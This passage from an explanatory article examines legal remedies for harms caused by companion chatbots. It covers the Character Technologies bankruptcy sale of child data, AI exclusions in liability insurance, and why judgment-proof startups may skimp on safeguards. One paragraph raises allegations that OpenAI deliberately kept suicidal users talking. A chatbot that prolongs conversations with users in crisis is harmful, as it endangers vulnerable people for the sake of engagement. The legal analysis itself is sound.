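The states got part of what they asked for. Judge Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder only after Character Technologies revealed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The company now says the buyer will not get the accounts or data of users under 18. But the sale may still include the accounts of children who registered as adults with a false birth date.

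For injured users, the chats are also evidence. Jones wants the court to consider whether the models themselves should be sold, and points to Federal Trade Commission orders that made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Destroying the models would protect privacy, but it could also eliminate the version a plaintiff's expert needs to test. A family considering a suit should ask the bankruptcy court to preserve the child's chats and the relevant model. The family should also request what the company told bidders about its safety failures, since the states say bidders received information that the court did not.

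### Insurers and AI exclusions

Liability insurance can still pay when the insured company is bankrupt. California requires most liability policies to include a provision that the policyholder's bankruptcy does not release the insurer. It also lets an injured person with a judgment against the policyholder sue the insurer directly, up to the policy limit.

But insurers are becoming wary of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. These forms do not show how many chatbot companies have lost coverage, and specialist insurers do sell AI policies.

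Even a policy without an AI exclusion may not cover the most serious allegations. General liability policies usually cover accidents, and California bars insurance for willful harm and punitive damages. A family that proves OpenAI deliberately kept suicidal users talking might therefore win a larger award but be unable to collect it from the insurer. That matters little against a company as large as OpenAI, but it could decide whether a family suing the maker of a small app recovers anything. Policies for directors and officers commonly exclude bodily injury, so founders may not be covered either.

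### Does the threat of a lawsuit still work?

Economists call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment proof". Steven Shavell of Harvard showed in 1986 why such a company may take too little care. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 million liability from 3% to 1%. It would save $2 million on average, so a reasonable company would install it. A startup worth $20 million can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would save its owners only $400,000 on average. They may skip it, even though the law holds the startup to the same standard of care.

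Small companion apps are the most likely to behave this way, and some have recruited the teenagers whom Character.AI turned away. Suits against suppliers can fill part of the gap, because a model company that risks paying for an app's failures has a reason to demand crisis safeguards in its contracts and cut off customers that ignore them. If the rule is too broad, suppliers could refuse to serve companion apps, or developers could switch to downloadable models that nobody monitors. The requirement of substantial participation or actual knowledge limits that risk.

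A legislature could also require companion apps to carry insurance, as most states do with drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to check an app's safeguards before covering it. But if insurers kept excluding AI from their policies, the law would force small apps to close and leave the market to companies large enough to insure themselves.
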